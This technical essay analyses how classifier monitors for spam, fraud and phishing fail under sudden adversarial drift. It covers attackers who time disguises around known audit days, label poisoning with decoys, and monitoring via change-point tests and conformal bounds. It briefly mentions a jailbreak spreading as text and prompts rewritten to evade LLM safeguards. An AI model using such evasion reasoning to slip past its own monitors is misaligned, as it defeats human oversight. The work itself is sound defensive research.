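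### Why a total can look smooth

Suppose a mail filter receives 2,000 malicious messages a day, 20 from each of 100 independent groups. Over 100 days, each group switches once, on a random day, to a disguise that cuts the filter's recall on its mail from 90% to 40%. Each switch lowers overall recall by half a percentage point.

Overall recall then falls from 90% to 40% at an average of half a point a day. Halfway through, it has about a 95% chance of being between 60% and 70%. A chart of overall recall would show a fairly even slope, although every group changed abruptly.

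Now suppose one seller offers the disguise to all 100 groups, and they all adopt it on day 50. Recall starts and ends at the same levels as before and has the same expected average over the 100 days, about 65%. An evaluation that reported only the average would score the two cases the same. The next table adds a case in between, in which ten sellers each supply ten groups and release their disguises on random days.

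| Who decides when to switch | Drop in recall per decision | Days with a drop | Typical worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent groups | 0.5 points | about 63 | 2 points |
| 10 sellers | 5 points | about 10 | 5 points |
| 1 seller | 50 points | 1 | 50 points |

How smooth the total drift is thus depends on how many attackers decide independently when to change. Attackers who buy the same kit or copy one another don't decide independently. Neither do attackers who react to the same filter update, since an update that blocks an old template gives everyone who uses it a reason to change at once. Jailbreaks may spread even faster, because a prompt like the one reported for Fable 5 is only text, and anyone who receives it can try it the same day.

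The groups are also unlikely to be equal in size. Among LAMDA's 100 largest malware families, the smallest has 186 apps and the largest has 32,475, about 16% of all the apps in those families. If one group sent 16% of the malicious mail and switched to the same disguise, overall recall would fall by eight points in a day.

Aggregation could explain much of the apparent conflict in the malware evidence. Alam and colleagues measured distances for whole collections, which can change gradually even when new families arrive abruptly. But we can't assume that totals change smoothly, because LightGBM's fall between 2016 and 2017 appeared in the total for all of LAMDA's malware.

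### What records would settle the question

An operator needs each attack family's daily recall and volume to tell independent changes from a shared one. Sharp drops on unrelated days would suggest that attackers made separate decisions, while drops in many families on the same day would suggest a common cause, such as a shared kit or a change to the filter.

The mail operator can't collect this from random audits. Even if the operator used all 500 weekly labels on a random sample of all mail, the sample would contain only about ten malicious messages, or one for every ten groups. An audit of the mail let through could distinguish the two extreme cases in hindsight, because the expected number of misses would rise from about one a week to six, slowly in one case and all at once in the other. It could not reliably distinguish drift caused by ten sellers from drift caused by 100 groups, because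 each seller's release would raise the expected number of misses in a weekly audit by only about half a miss.

Looking back at past attacks takes fewer resources. The operator can store messages with their arrival times, original scores and the version of the filter that produced them. When analysts later identify an attack, they can search the archive for messages with the same link or bank account and count how many the filter flagged each day. This method misses attacks that nobody discovers, and it works poorly for attacks that belong to no larger group. In LAMDA, 84% of the malware apps from 2021 were the only members of their families.

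The filter's version matters because the defender's own system can cause a sudden fall in recall. Alam and colleagues cite DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector whose performance suddenly collapsed because of self-poisoning. Better measurement can also cause a jump, and probably explains Cloudflare's October rise in malicious email.

None of these studies gives daily figures by type of attack for fraud, spam or phishing. The malware results may not apply to these attacks, since rewording an email is probably easier than rebuilding a working program. Ginart and colleagues used an inbox with real spam in date order, but to compare ways of obtaining labels, not to find out when the spam changed.

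Fraud records need particular care with dates. In the card-fraud system described earlier, blocking most compromised cards took up to a week or ten days. If analysts counted cases by the day of the block, a new technique that every fraudster adopted overnight would appear to spread over more than a week. They would have to count by the day of the payment to see the jump.

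## What goes wrong when the drift is not smooth?

When recall drops overnight, a method that assumes smooth drift can give a wrong estimate with a narrow error band. In the earlier Gaussian process example, two audits, each with a standard error of 0.02, found recall of 0.90 in week 0 and 0.86 in week 4. Suppose attackers adopt a new disguise in week 5, and recall falls to 0.45 and stays there.

### The forecast after the drop

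The forecast for week 6 is still 0.86 ± 0.05. Nobody has labelled anything since week 4, so no method based on labels could have detected the attack. The narrow band is a separate problem, because with fixed settings its width doesn't depend on what the audits found. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022) rely on this property in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* to keep the usual formula for the variance even when an adversary has altered the observations.

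If reviewers had also run an audit in week 5 and found recall of 0.45, that result would be 14 standard deviations below the forecast. The estimate for the week would move to 0.64, and its band would still narrow from ±0.04 to ±0.03, because the formula treats the audit as one more measurement of a slowly changing quantity, however far it falls from the forecast.

Now suppose the next audit comes in week 8 instead, and finds recall of 0.45 with the same standard error as before.

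| Week | True recall | Estimate before the week 8 audit | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

The sudden drop now looks like a gradual decline, and the true value lies outside the band in all five weeks. Even the estimate for week 4 has fallen, although the audit that week found 0.86. An analyst who used this curve to date the attack would place it too early, and might blame an ageing filter instead of a new disguise. Without further labels, the forecast then rises to 0.61 by week 12 as it returns towards the prior mean.

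A plain audit of 500 messages would correct the estimate even less, because its standard error during the attack is about 0.07. If a plain audit in week 8 found 0.45, the estimate for that week would fall only to 0.77.

### Audits on a known day

Attackers who know when audits happen can do more damage. Suppose reviewers label 500 messages from Monday's mail each week. The attackers could work this out if their disguises always stopped working on Tuesdays. They then send no disguised messages on Mondays and 2,000 on each of the other six days. The audit keeps finding about one miss a week, which implies recall of 90%, but recall over the whole week is 48%, and 12,000 disguised messages get through.

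A Gaussian process makes this worse by applying Monday's result to the rest of the week. With a length-scale of four weeks, it gives recall on Monday and Thursday a correlation of 0.99, so its estimate for Thursday is only slightly more uncertain than its estimate for Monday.

If reviewers instead spread the labels at random over the week, pausing on Mondays hardly helps the attackers. The other six days still produce an average of one to two misses each, and 97% of the time the week's total is at least five.

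The operator could also put all 500 labels on one randomly chosen day each week. An attacker could then no longer avoid review by pausing on a regular schedule, but reviewers would not see a single-day attack six times out of seven. If the labels were spread over the week, reviewers would have a 77% chance of seeing at least one of the 2,000 disguised messages sent on the day of the attack. One extra miss would not set off an alarm, but an analyst who examined the message could search the archive for others like it.

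### Poisoned labels

The discussion so far has assumed that labels are correct, but attackers can also try to corrupt them, which is called poisoning. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts individual corrupted items, such as ones with wrong labels or altered features. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker inserts a group of items that together look like a genuine new pattern. Instance-based poisoning mainly interferes with learning from real drift, while concept-based poisoning can also set off a false drift alarm and make the classifier adapt to a change that never happened.

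Mail attackers can corrupt the labels indirectly by sending messages that reviewers will mislabel. Suppose they send 1,000 harmless decoys a day that pass the filter but look fraudulent to a reviewer. An audit of 500 messages would then count about six misses in a normal week, and an alarm set at five misses would go off in 73% of weeks. If the operator responded by retraining on those labels, the filter would start to block genuine mail that resembled the decoys.

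Poisoning can also hide an attack. If reviewers label half of the disguised messages as genuine invoices, the audit finds about six misses instead of eleven, so measured recall is 60% instead of 45%.

Korycki and Krawczyk add that poisoned items can waste the label budget even when experts label them correctly. The amount wasted depends on how the operator chooses items to label. In a random audit, 1,000 decoys a day would take up about five of the week's 500 labels. With uncertainty sampling, the same decoys could take up all 500 if their scores were close to 0.5.

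Korycki and Krawczyk tested six drift detectors on twelve data streams, including records of network intrusions and of attacks by hijacked household devices. They either gave 5% to 25% of the items a wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 items each. With the five standard detectors, the classifier's accuracy often approached chance as the share of wrong labels grew, and inserted concepts did more harm than wrong labels. Their own detector, a small neural network that limits the influence of unusual items, did best on every stream.

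They also repeated the tests with labels for only 5% to 30% of the items. Averaged over the streams, their detector's robustness score under concept-based poisoning fell from 0.75 to 0.66, while the best standard detector's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The paper's formula defines this score as a loss, but its text and rankings treat higher values as better, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the scores. Even the smallest share of labels was 70 times the mail operator's. The simulated attacker also chose items and wrong labels at random, a much weaker attack than one based on studying the detector.

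### The cost of corruption in Gaussian process bandits

The clearest theory about false observations in Gaussian processes comes from bandit problems. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks a point, such as a setting for a robot, and observes a noisy value there. It uses a Gaussian process to look for the point with the highest value. Its regret is the total gap between that highest value and the values at the points it picked.

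Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, add an adversary who can alter the observations by a total of at most C. They argue that regret must grow at least in proportion to C, whatever algorithm the learner uses. The adversary can make the best point look ordinary until the alterations add up to C, and doubling C doubles the number of rounds this can last.

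A Gaussian process also spreads the error in any observation to nearby weeks. In the two-audit example, a week 4 result that is 10 percentage points too high raises the estimate by 5 points in week 2, 8.5 in week 6 and 6 in week 8, without widening any of the bands.

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett's remedy is to widen the band by C × σ / √λ on each side, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and λ is the noise variance. If the operator allows for a total error of 0.10 across the two audits, the week 6 forecast changes from 0.86 ± 0.05 to 0.86 ± 0.19. Allowing for a total error of about 0.26 would extend the band down to 0.45, but would also push its upper end well above 1.

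Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) reduced the harm by repeating the same choices and averaging the results, so that the adversary needs more corruption to shift each average. They tested this on a simulated function with 50,000 observations and C = 50. A standard method that does not allow for corruption kept losing at a steady rate under four of the five attacks, even though the budget was only 0.001 per observation. Two robust methods withstood all five. Both required C to be known in advance, and the researchers shrank the extra width because the theoretical value was too conservative in practice. Repetition would also reduce how many messages the mail operator can audit, since having two reviewers check each message halves the number.

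Randomness matters here, as it does for audit timing. In the 2020 model, the adversary knows the probability of each choice but not the choice itself. If the learner doesn't randomise, the adversary knows the choice too. Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove that every rule without randomness has a worst-case regret that grows faster than C alone, by a factor that increases with the number of rounds. For the squared-exponential kernel, this factor is a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof doesn't show that randomising removes this factor, and the best guarantee known at the time was for a rule without randomness.

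All this work assumes that the underlying function stays fixed and only the observations are false. A band widened to allow for corruption therefore protects against wrong audits of a stable filter. It isn't designed for a real drop in recall, which makes correct audits out of date.

### Models that allow sudden changes

Shortening the length-scale is the simplest way to prepare for sudden drops, but it isn't enough on its own. With a length-scale of one week, the forecast for week 6 is 0.88 ± 0.10, which still excludes 0.45. The band can't extend much beyond two prior standard deviations, so to include 0.45 the operator would also have to raise the prior standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.22. The forecast one week after a precise audit would then have a band of ±0.34. To keep the band narrow, the operator would need such an audit every week, at about 9,800 labels each, or twenty times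 the budget.

Another option is a rougher kernel. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model a function that changes a little at every step, which is equivalent to using the rough Matérn kernel over time. This allows jagged curves but not jumps.

A change-point model does allow jumps. In its simplest form, recall is 0.86 until some week and 0.45 from then on. The audits in weeks 4 and 8 show that recall dropped between them but not in which week, so weeks 5, 6, 7 and 8 are equally likely. The table compares the estimates from these models after the week 8 audit. The two kernels keep the original prior standard deviation of 0.05.

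| Week | Rough Matérn, 4 weeks | Squared-exponential, 1 week | Change point, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The rough kernel still produces a gradual decline. The short length-scale puts the drop too late, with recall above 0.8 in weeks 5 and 6. The change-point model's estimate for week 6 is 0.66, the same as the original smooth estimate, but it is the average of two equally likely values, 0.86 and 0.45. An operator who sees both values knows to search the archive for the date of the change.

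Before the week 8 audit, the change-point model can only estimate the probability that a drop has happened, and the estimate depends on how often the operator expects jumps. If the operator expects one jump a year, the chance of a jump in the two weeks after an audit is 4%. At one a month, the chance is about 40%, so the forecast is of little use without another audit. The available records of attacks are too coarse to show which rate is right.

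### Testing for a change and starting again

An operator can also keep the smooth model and test whether new audits fit it. Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes*, calculate

T = (y − m)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m)

over a window of recent observations. This measures how far the results are from what the Gaussian process expects, allowing for the correlations between them. If nothing has changed and the settings are right, T follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are observations in the window. The operator chooses the false alarm rate, and the test raises an alarm if T is unusually high or unusually low.

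For the audits in weeks 0 and 4, T is 0.6, well within the normal range. Adding the week 8 audit raises it to 85. With three audits and a false alarm rate of 5%, the upper limit is 9.3, so the test detects the change easily, though not before week 8. The test could miss a smaller drop, because recall measured in the week 8 audit would have to be below about 0.73 to raise an alarm. If all three were ordinary audits of 500 messages, that threshold would be about 0.57, or seven misses. Counting misses and raising an alarm at five would be more sensitive here. If the operator ran the test weekly, a 5% false alarm rate would also mean two or three false alarms a year.

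After an alarm, Isupova and colleagues suggest estimating new settings and restarting the test. Restarting discards the misleading audits from before the attack but leaves the operator with very little data. Bringing the band back to its week 4 width would take about 8,500 random labels, or seventeen weeks of the budget. A false alarm causes almost as long a delay, since measuring normal recall to within 5 percentage points takes twelve weeks.

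The next table shows the trade-off for resets based on the number of misses in a weekly audit of 500. As before, the small attack adds 200 disguised messages a day and the large one 2,000.

| Misses needed for a reset | Average time between false resets | Average wait, small attack | Average wait, large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 4 | 48 weeks | 7 weeks | 1 week |
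| 5 | 240 weeks | 17 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 in each of two successive weeks | 150 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |

Resetting after three misses detects small attacks quickly, but it would also cause a false reset about every twelve weeks. Each false reset would discard the operator's accumulated data just as the data became precise enough to be useful.

*DAO-GP Drift Aware Online Non-Linear Regression Gaussian-Process* (Abu-Shaira, Rattani and Shi, 2025) describes a system that varies its response with the size of the change. The system compares its accuracy on each new batch with the previous 30 readings. If accuracy declines, it retunes the kernel's settings on recent data. If the decline is large and retuning doesn't restore accuracy, it switches to another kernel. It also gives observations less weight as they age.

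The user sets the false alarm rate for large declines, which was 0.6% per batch in the experiments. With only 30 readings to estimate normal variation, the actual rate would be closer to 1%. This setting doesn't limit false alarms for small declines, and in the experiments a reading only had to be more than 0.005 below average to count as one. Recall measured from weekly audits of 500 varies by about 0.09 by chance, so nearly half of the mail operator's readings would count as small declines and trigger retuning. A reading would have to fall below about 0.67 to count as a large decline, and that threshold would catch the large attack but usually miss the small one.

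DAO-GP also needs labels in every batch. With one audit a week, the mail operator would wait 31 weeks to fill the window. Daily audits would fill it in a month, but with only 71 labels a day, most days' samples would contain no misses, so measured recall on those days would be 100%.

Abu-Shaira and colleagues tested DAO-GP on two artificial streams, each with one abrupt change halfway through. It explained 99.9% and 91.8% of the variance in the test data, which were the last fifth of each stream. The scores therefore measure how well the system had recovered by then, not how large its errors were just after the change. The theory behind the system assumes that no change happens within a batch.

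An operator could avoid change detection by resetting on a schedule. Bogunovic and colleagues (2016) compared regular resets with gradually reducing the weight of old data. Both did much better than treating all data as equally recent, and gradual forgetting did better than resets. Their model assumes the function changes at a steady rate, so these results are weaker evidence about sudden attacks. They also prove that if the function keeps changing at a fixed rate, every method's expected regret grows in proportion to time.

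For the mail filter, a reset every four weeks would limit how long audits from before an attack could distort the estimate. But the operator would never have more than 2,000 labels, enough to measure normal recall to within about 9 percentage points at best.

### Confirming a change

A second test can reduce false resets. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adds statistical tests to a method that continually updates the probability of a recent change. The tests confirm or reject each proposed change point, and they work even when the kernel's settings are imprecise. The last row of the reset table uses a simpler confirmation: a second weekly audit must also find at least three misses. Compared with resetting after a single audit with three misses, this cuts false resets from one every 12 weeks to one every 150, but doubles the average wait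 for the large attack.

Outliers make it harder to tell a real change from an error. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) combines change-point detection with a filter that limits the influence of outliers. On simulated data with many outliers, the version that did not limit their influence found too many change points.

Protection against outliers can also delay the response to an attack. The week 8 audit was nine standard deviations below the forecast. A method that discounts such results as errors would keep the estimate near 0.86, while one that always accepts them would reset whenever a reviewer made a serious mistake or attackers planted convincing decoys. A second reviewer could check the same messages and might expose a careless mistake within a day. Waiting a week for another random audit would show whether the misses continue,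 but if the attack is real, another 14,000 disguised messages would get through during that week.

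## What can be guaranteed without assuming smooth drift?

An operator can get some guarantees about past errors without assuming smooth drift. Online conformal prediction controls the average error rate over a long run of past items. Labeling a random sample from a recent window lets the operator put an upper limit on the error rate in that window. Neither method limits the chance that the filter is wrong about the next message.

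### A threshold that corrects itself

Online conformal prediction outputs a set of possible classes for each example. It makes later sets larger when the true class was missing from the set and smaller when it was included. It needs no model of how the data change.

A 5% error target for all mail would be useless, because a filter that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 2% of messages. The operator can instead apply the rule to malicious messages alone and count an error when one gets through. The filter's threshold then moves after each malicious message:

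new threshold = old threshold − η(e − α)

Here α is the 5% target, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the message got through and 0 if the filter caught it. A miss lowers the threshold by 0.95η, so the filter flags more mail. A catch raises it by 0.05η. The threshold holds steady only when there is one miss for every 19 catches, which is a 5% miss rate.

The guarantee follows from adding up these moves. After T malicious messages, the threshold has fallen in total by η times the number of misses above target. It can't fall far below the lowest possible score, because the filter then flags everything, nothing gets through and the threshold can only rise. For the same reason it can't rise far above the highest score. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, give the resulting bound for scores between 0 and B:

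|error rate − α| ≤ (B + η) / (ηT)

With scores from 0 to 1 and a step size of 0.01, the number of misses stays within 101 of the target. Over a normal week of 14,000 malicious messages, the miss rate is therefore within 0.7 percentage points of 5%. This guarantee holds for any sequence of messages, including one that an attacker designs. But the rule requires the outcome for every malicious message, including those that nobody noticed.

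### When labels are rare

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapted the rule for robots that learn from a person who steps in only occasionally. When a label arrives, the adapted rule divides the threshold correction by the probability p of seeing that label. When no label arrives, it leaves the threshold unchanged. Averaged over the random choice of labels, the threshold moves as much as it would if every label arrived.

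If 1% of malicious messages get a label, each correction is multiplied by 100, so an observed miss lowers the threshold by 95 step sizes and an observed catch raises it by 5. With a constant step size, the bound becomes (B + η/p) / (ηT). The table shows the resulting options for an operator who receives 2,000 malicious messages a day.

| Step size | Change after an observed miss | Change after an observed catch | Time until the expected miss rate must be within 1 point of 5% |
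|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.95 | +0.05 | 10 days |
| 0.001 | −0.095 | +0.005 | 55 days |
| 0.0001 | −0.0095 | +0.0005 | 505 days |

With the largest step, one observed miss moves a threshold of 0.5 to −0.45, and the filter flags all mail. The threshold returns to 0 after nine observed catches, which take almost half a day at 20 labelled malicious messages a day. In that time the filter blocks about 44,000 harmless messages. At the target miss rate, the operator would observe about one miss a day. The smallest step avoids these swings but guarantees almost nothing for over a year.

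Zhao and colleagues saw the same problem when they predicted Amazon's share price with 10% of the labels. With a large step size, dividing by the label probability produced much wider intervals than not dividing, but coverage was about the same. Smaller steps kept the intervals narrow and the coverage near its 90% target.

The mail operator can label only one message in 1,400, so each observed miss would cause a jump of 1,330 step sizes. Limiting that jump to 0.095 would mean waiting more than two years for the expected miss rate to come within one point of the target. Labels from reviewers who open every flagged message don't shorten the wait, because the bound depends on the smallest labelling probability, which is for mail the filter lets through.

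The bound also covers only the expected error rate. Zhao and colleagues state it as if it held in every run, but their proof averages over which labels arrive. If by chance no label arrives, the threshold never moves and the error rate can be anything. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states the guarantee as an expected value. Its method also lets the operator include a prior belief about the scores. They tested it on locating devices from radio signals in three buildings, with labels for 50%, 30% and 10% of the items. Over 2,400 items, the error rate approached its 10% target.

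### What a good average allows

Suppose attackers add the 2,000 disguised messages a day from the earlier example and keep sending them. In the first week, the filter misses 55% of malicious mail. If it then flags every message for ten weeks, it misses nothing, and its average miss rate over the eleven weeks is exactly 5%. This satisfies the guarantee, even though the filter let through 15,400 malicious messages in the first week and then blocked 96,000 harmless ones a day.

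A filter could even meet the target without examining the mail, by blocking everything on 19 of every 20 days and nothing on the remaining day.

Attackers can also manipulate the average, since they choose how much malicious mail to send. During the attack, 2,200 malicious messages a day get through. If the attackers also send 40,000 crude messages a day that the filter easily catches, the miss rate falls to 5%, and the rule has no reason to adjust the threshold. Anyone watching traffic would notice the extra volume, but the rule does not take it into account.

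Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, treat this as a game in which the goals are to keep the error rate on target and the prediction sets small. They cite a proof by Srinivas that no useful guarantee on set size is possible against an unrestricted adversary. For the mail filter, larger sets mean more blocked mail, so a guaranteed miss rate comes with no limit on false alarms. Principato and Stoltz's own strategy, which needs to see every outcome, keeps the error rate on target for any data and produces smaller sets when the opponent turns out not to be fully adversarial.

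### What the attacker may do and what the operator sees

More recent guarantees differ in how freely the adversary can act and in what the system learns afterwards. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) allows an adversary who reacts to the system's earlier choices. The system sees the true class if its prediction set contained it, and otherwise learns only that the set missed it, which is called semi-bandit feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), the system can either answer or request a label for each item, but not both. The adversary may know the classifier and the algorithm but must fix the whole stream in advance.

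| Work | Adversary | Feedback | Guarantee after T items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Any sequence | Each label with known probability p | Expected error rate within (B + η/p) / (ηT) of the target |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Any sequence | Each outcome with known probability | Same form, with the smallest p and constants that depend on the prior |
| Yang and colleagues | Reacts to earlier choices | Every outcome, and the class after a success | Error rate above target by at most regret / T plus a remainder |
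| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Any sequence | Every outcome, but some reports are false | Plain bound plus (\|F − M\| + max{αM, (1 − α)F}) / T |
| Skalse and colleagues | Fixes the stream in advance | Labels on random items that get no answer | Expected coverage at least β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3) |

In the fourth row, F is the number of successes reported as errors and M is the number of errors reported as successes. In the last row, K is the number of candidate thresholds, β is a coverage level that the operator sets, and the system requests labels for a fraction 1/T^(1/3) of the items.

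Yang and colleagues allow the strongest adversary, but they assume more feedback than the mail filter gets. Their learner finds out whether each prediction was right, which reveals every label when there are only two classes. In practice, nobody reports most of the harmful messages that the filter marks "harmless".

Their guarantee is a bound whose remainder contains the excess error rate, so the bound alone can't show that the excess disappears. Comparing the system with a set that contains every class, and so never misses, does show it. At a 5% target, their loss is 0.855 higher for an error than for a success, so if the average regret and the penalty for large sets both shrink to zero, the error rate must too. The error rate stays below 5%, but in the long run the method tends to produce larger sets than a 5% target requires. In their experiments, which cover limited periods, the sets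 stayed moderate in size.

False reports affect the threshold directly, because the rule holds the reported error rate at 5% regardless of the true rate. If reviewers report half of all errors as successes, the true rate settles at 10%.

Mistakes in the other direction cause over-blocking. If the reviewer wrongly labels one in every 500 harmless messages as malicious, each of those that the filter lets through counts as a miss. Even if the filter caught every malicious message, it would have to block about 43,000 harmless messages a day to bring the reported miss rate down to 5%. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in an image-recognition test, where the prediction sets grew as they randomly flipped more of the reports.

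One of their two remedies ignores reports that can't be true. If the threshold is so low that the filter flags everything, a reported miss must be a mistake, so the rule raises the threshold despite the report, which stops it from drifting further out of range. The remedy doesn't correct false reports while the threshold is within the normal range of scores.

Skalse and colleagues' setting is closest to the mail operator's, because labels come only from random requests. They adapted the label-efficient method of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, using thresholds as the candidates. With a million items and 32 thresholds, the system requests labels for 1% of items, and expected coverage is at least β minus 4.7 percentage points. To guarantee 95% expected coverage, the operator would have to set β to 99.7%. The system's internal reward would then barely favor precision, since the reward for the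 smallest correct set would be only 0.3% higher than for a set containing every class.

With a year of the mail operator's labels, a more general form of the bound guarantees coverage within about 2.4 percentage points of β. The filter's normal error rate across all mail is 1.2%, about half that margin, so the guarantee adds little.

Skalse and colleagues also tested the method on requests to language models. A small classifier labeled each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. With β at 75% and 64 thresholds, the prediction sets contained the true class for 72% of the rewritten prompts, against a guaranteed minimum of about 48%. The sets held three classes on average, so an operator would still need a rule for prompts that might be either safe or dangerous. The system requested about 5% of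 the labels and performed nearly as well as a method that saw all of them. The rewritten prompts came from a fixed collection, so nobody adapted to the system during the test.

### Recalibrating against any sequence

Recalibration can also do without assumptions about drift. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, present a method for forecasts of numerical quantities, building on older algorithms for yes-or-no outcomes. It works as follows:

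1. The method divides the range of predicted probabilities into intervals and runs a separate calibration algorithm in each.
2. When the original model gives a probability, the algorithm for that interval replaces it with one from a fixed grid.
3. Once the outcome is known, every algorithm updates itself.

The calibration algorithms are often randomised. An attacker who knew the next forecast could send a harmless message whenever it was above 0.5 and a malicious one whenever it was below, and the forecasts would never become calibrated. Randomising the forecast after the attacker has committed to a message prevents this.

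Deshpande and colleagues prove that, for any sequence, the average calibration error falls to at most a chosen tolerance ε, and the average loss ends up at most ε higher than the original model's. Both results hold with probability 1 over the method's random choices. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.251 to 0.052 on records of Facebook comments, and from 0.332 to 0.116 on data about the energy efficiency of buildings.

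The method needs a label for every item. If the mail operator ran it only on a random sample, the stated guarantee would cover only that sample. With the algorithm Deshpande and colleagues recommend, the part of the error that shrinks over time is of order 1/(ε√T), where ε is the tolerance and T is the number of labels. At 500 labels a week and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 0.45 after a week and 0.06 after a year, ignoring a constant factor that they don't specify.

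The calibration error is an average weighted by how often the method makes each forecast. Flagged messages make up less than 3% of mail, so their probabilities could all be wrong by 30 points and add less than one point to the average. Calibrated forecasts also need not separate the classes. During the attack, a forecast of 2.3% for every message the filter lets through would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the disguised ones.

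### An upper limit for the recent window

A long average can hide a bad week, so an operator may prefer a guarantee about recent mail. Drift2Act, the system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, labels a random sample from a recent window and adds a safety margin to the sample's error rate. For n labels and a permitted failure probability δ, the margin is

√(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n)

The bound is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee holds however often the operator checks the results and whenever they stop labelling. The proof achieves this by dividing δ among all possible sample sizes. With 500 labels and a δ of 5%, the margin is 12.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a single audit whose size the operator fixed in advance. Drift2Act divides δ again among successive windows, so with weekly audits the margin grows from 12.8 points in the first week to 15.6 after a year.

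The proof assumes random sampling and losses between 0 and 1, but not gradual drift. The bound on the window's average error rate therefore holds even if an attack begins suddenly.

For the mail filter, though, the margin is far too wide to expose the attack. The attack raises the overall error rate from 1.2% to 3.2%, so the upper limit in the first week would typically rise from about 14% to 16%. In Drift2Act's experiments, anything up to 20% counts as safe. If the mail operator set that threshold low enough to catch the attack, the filter would fail the test in normal weeks too.

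Much of this width comes from a formula that ignores how rare errors are. The earlier audit of 500 messages found one miss, which gave an interval for the miss rate with an upper limit of 1.1%, although that interval is valid only if the results are checked once.

The window also lags behind the present because labels take time to arrive. Drift2Act's algorithm uses a window that ended one label delay ago, so it excludes any attack that began since then. If an attack began shortly before the window ended, older mail dilutes its effect on the average error rate. For example, if the error rate jumps from 5% to 60% for the last fifth of the window, the average is only 16%.

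### Choosing a response

Drift2Act uses this upper limit to choose an action. It also estimates the kind of drift from changes in the inputs, the classifier's uncertainty and its calibration. If the upper limit is at or below 20%, the system can do nothing, recalibrate, make small adaptations to the model or buy more labels. It picks the option with the highest expected benefit after costs, using a table of how much each action helps with each kind of drift.

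If the limit is above 20%, the system hands some items to people instead of answering them. It then schedules a rollback to an earlier model, or a retraining if it has rolled back too recently. An operator could use the same order of responses with a better bound.

The next table compares the full system with a version that chose its actions without the upper limit. A violation is a time step with an error rate above 20%, and costs are in the paper's units.

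| Data | Violations with / without the limit | Recovery time with / without | Cost with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from several hospitals | 0 / 7 | 62 / 98 steps | 24.6 / 18.7 |
| Pictures in several styles | 1 / 11 | 88 / 141 steps | 29.8 / 22.5 |
| Artificially altered photographs | 0 / 8 | 58 / 84 steps | 21.2 / 16.8 |

These numbers are inconsistent. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate is back at or below 20%, so a recovery that takes 62 steps should produce at least 62 violations, not zero. The reported costs also seem to exclude the labels used to compute the upper limit. If a model's true error rate is 10%, showing that it is below 20% takes about 880 labels. At the paper's price of 0.05 per label, that costs 44 units, more than the total cost on any of the three streams. The results are therefore weak evidence for the size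 of the benefit.

Averages also hid poor performance in some groups. On the pictures in several styles, accuracy in the worst group fell to 61% even with the limit in place. The method can bound each group separately by sampling within it, but then every group needs enough labels.

### Betting on errors

Cao's method from November 2026 handles rare errors better. The operator picks a highest acceptable error rate τ, and the monitor keeps a score like the winnings of a gambler who bets that errors are more common than τ. After each labelled item, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 + λ(1 − τ) for an error or 1 − λτ for a correct answer, where λ is the size of the bet. If the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1 before the next bet. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit A.

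As long as the chance of an error never exceeds τ, no bet makes a profit on average. Cao proves that the probability of a false alarm within the first m items is then at most m/A. This bound holds however the inputs change, even if the data depend on earlier label requests.

Suppose the mail operator accepts a miss rate of up to 0.5% among messages the filter lets through. The normal rate is 0.2%, and the attack raises it to about 2.3%. With bets tuned to this attack, each miss multiplies the score by 4.5, and each harmless message reduces it by 1.8%. If the operator runs the monitor only on labelled messages and sets A to 260,000, the chance of a false alarm in a year is at most 10%. Detecting the attack takes about 750 labels, or ten days.

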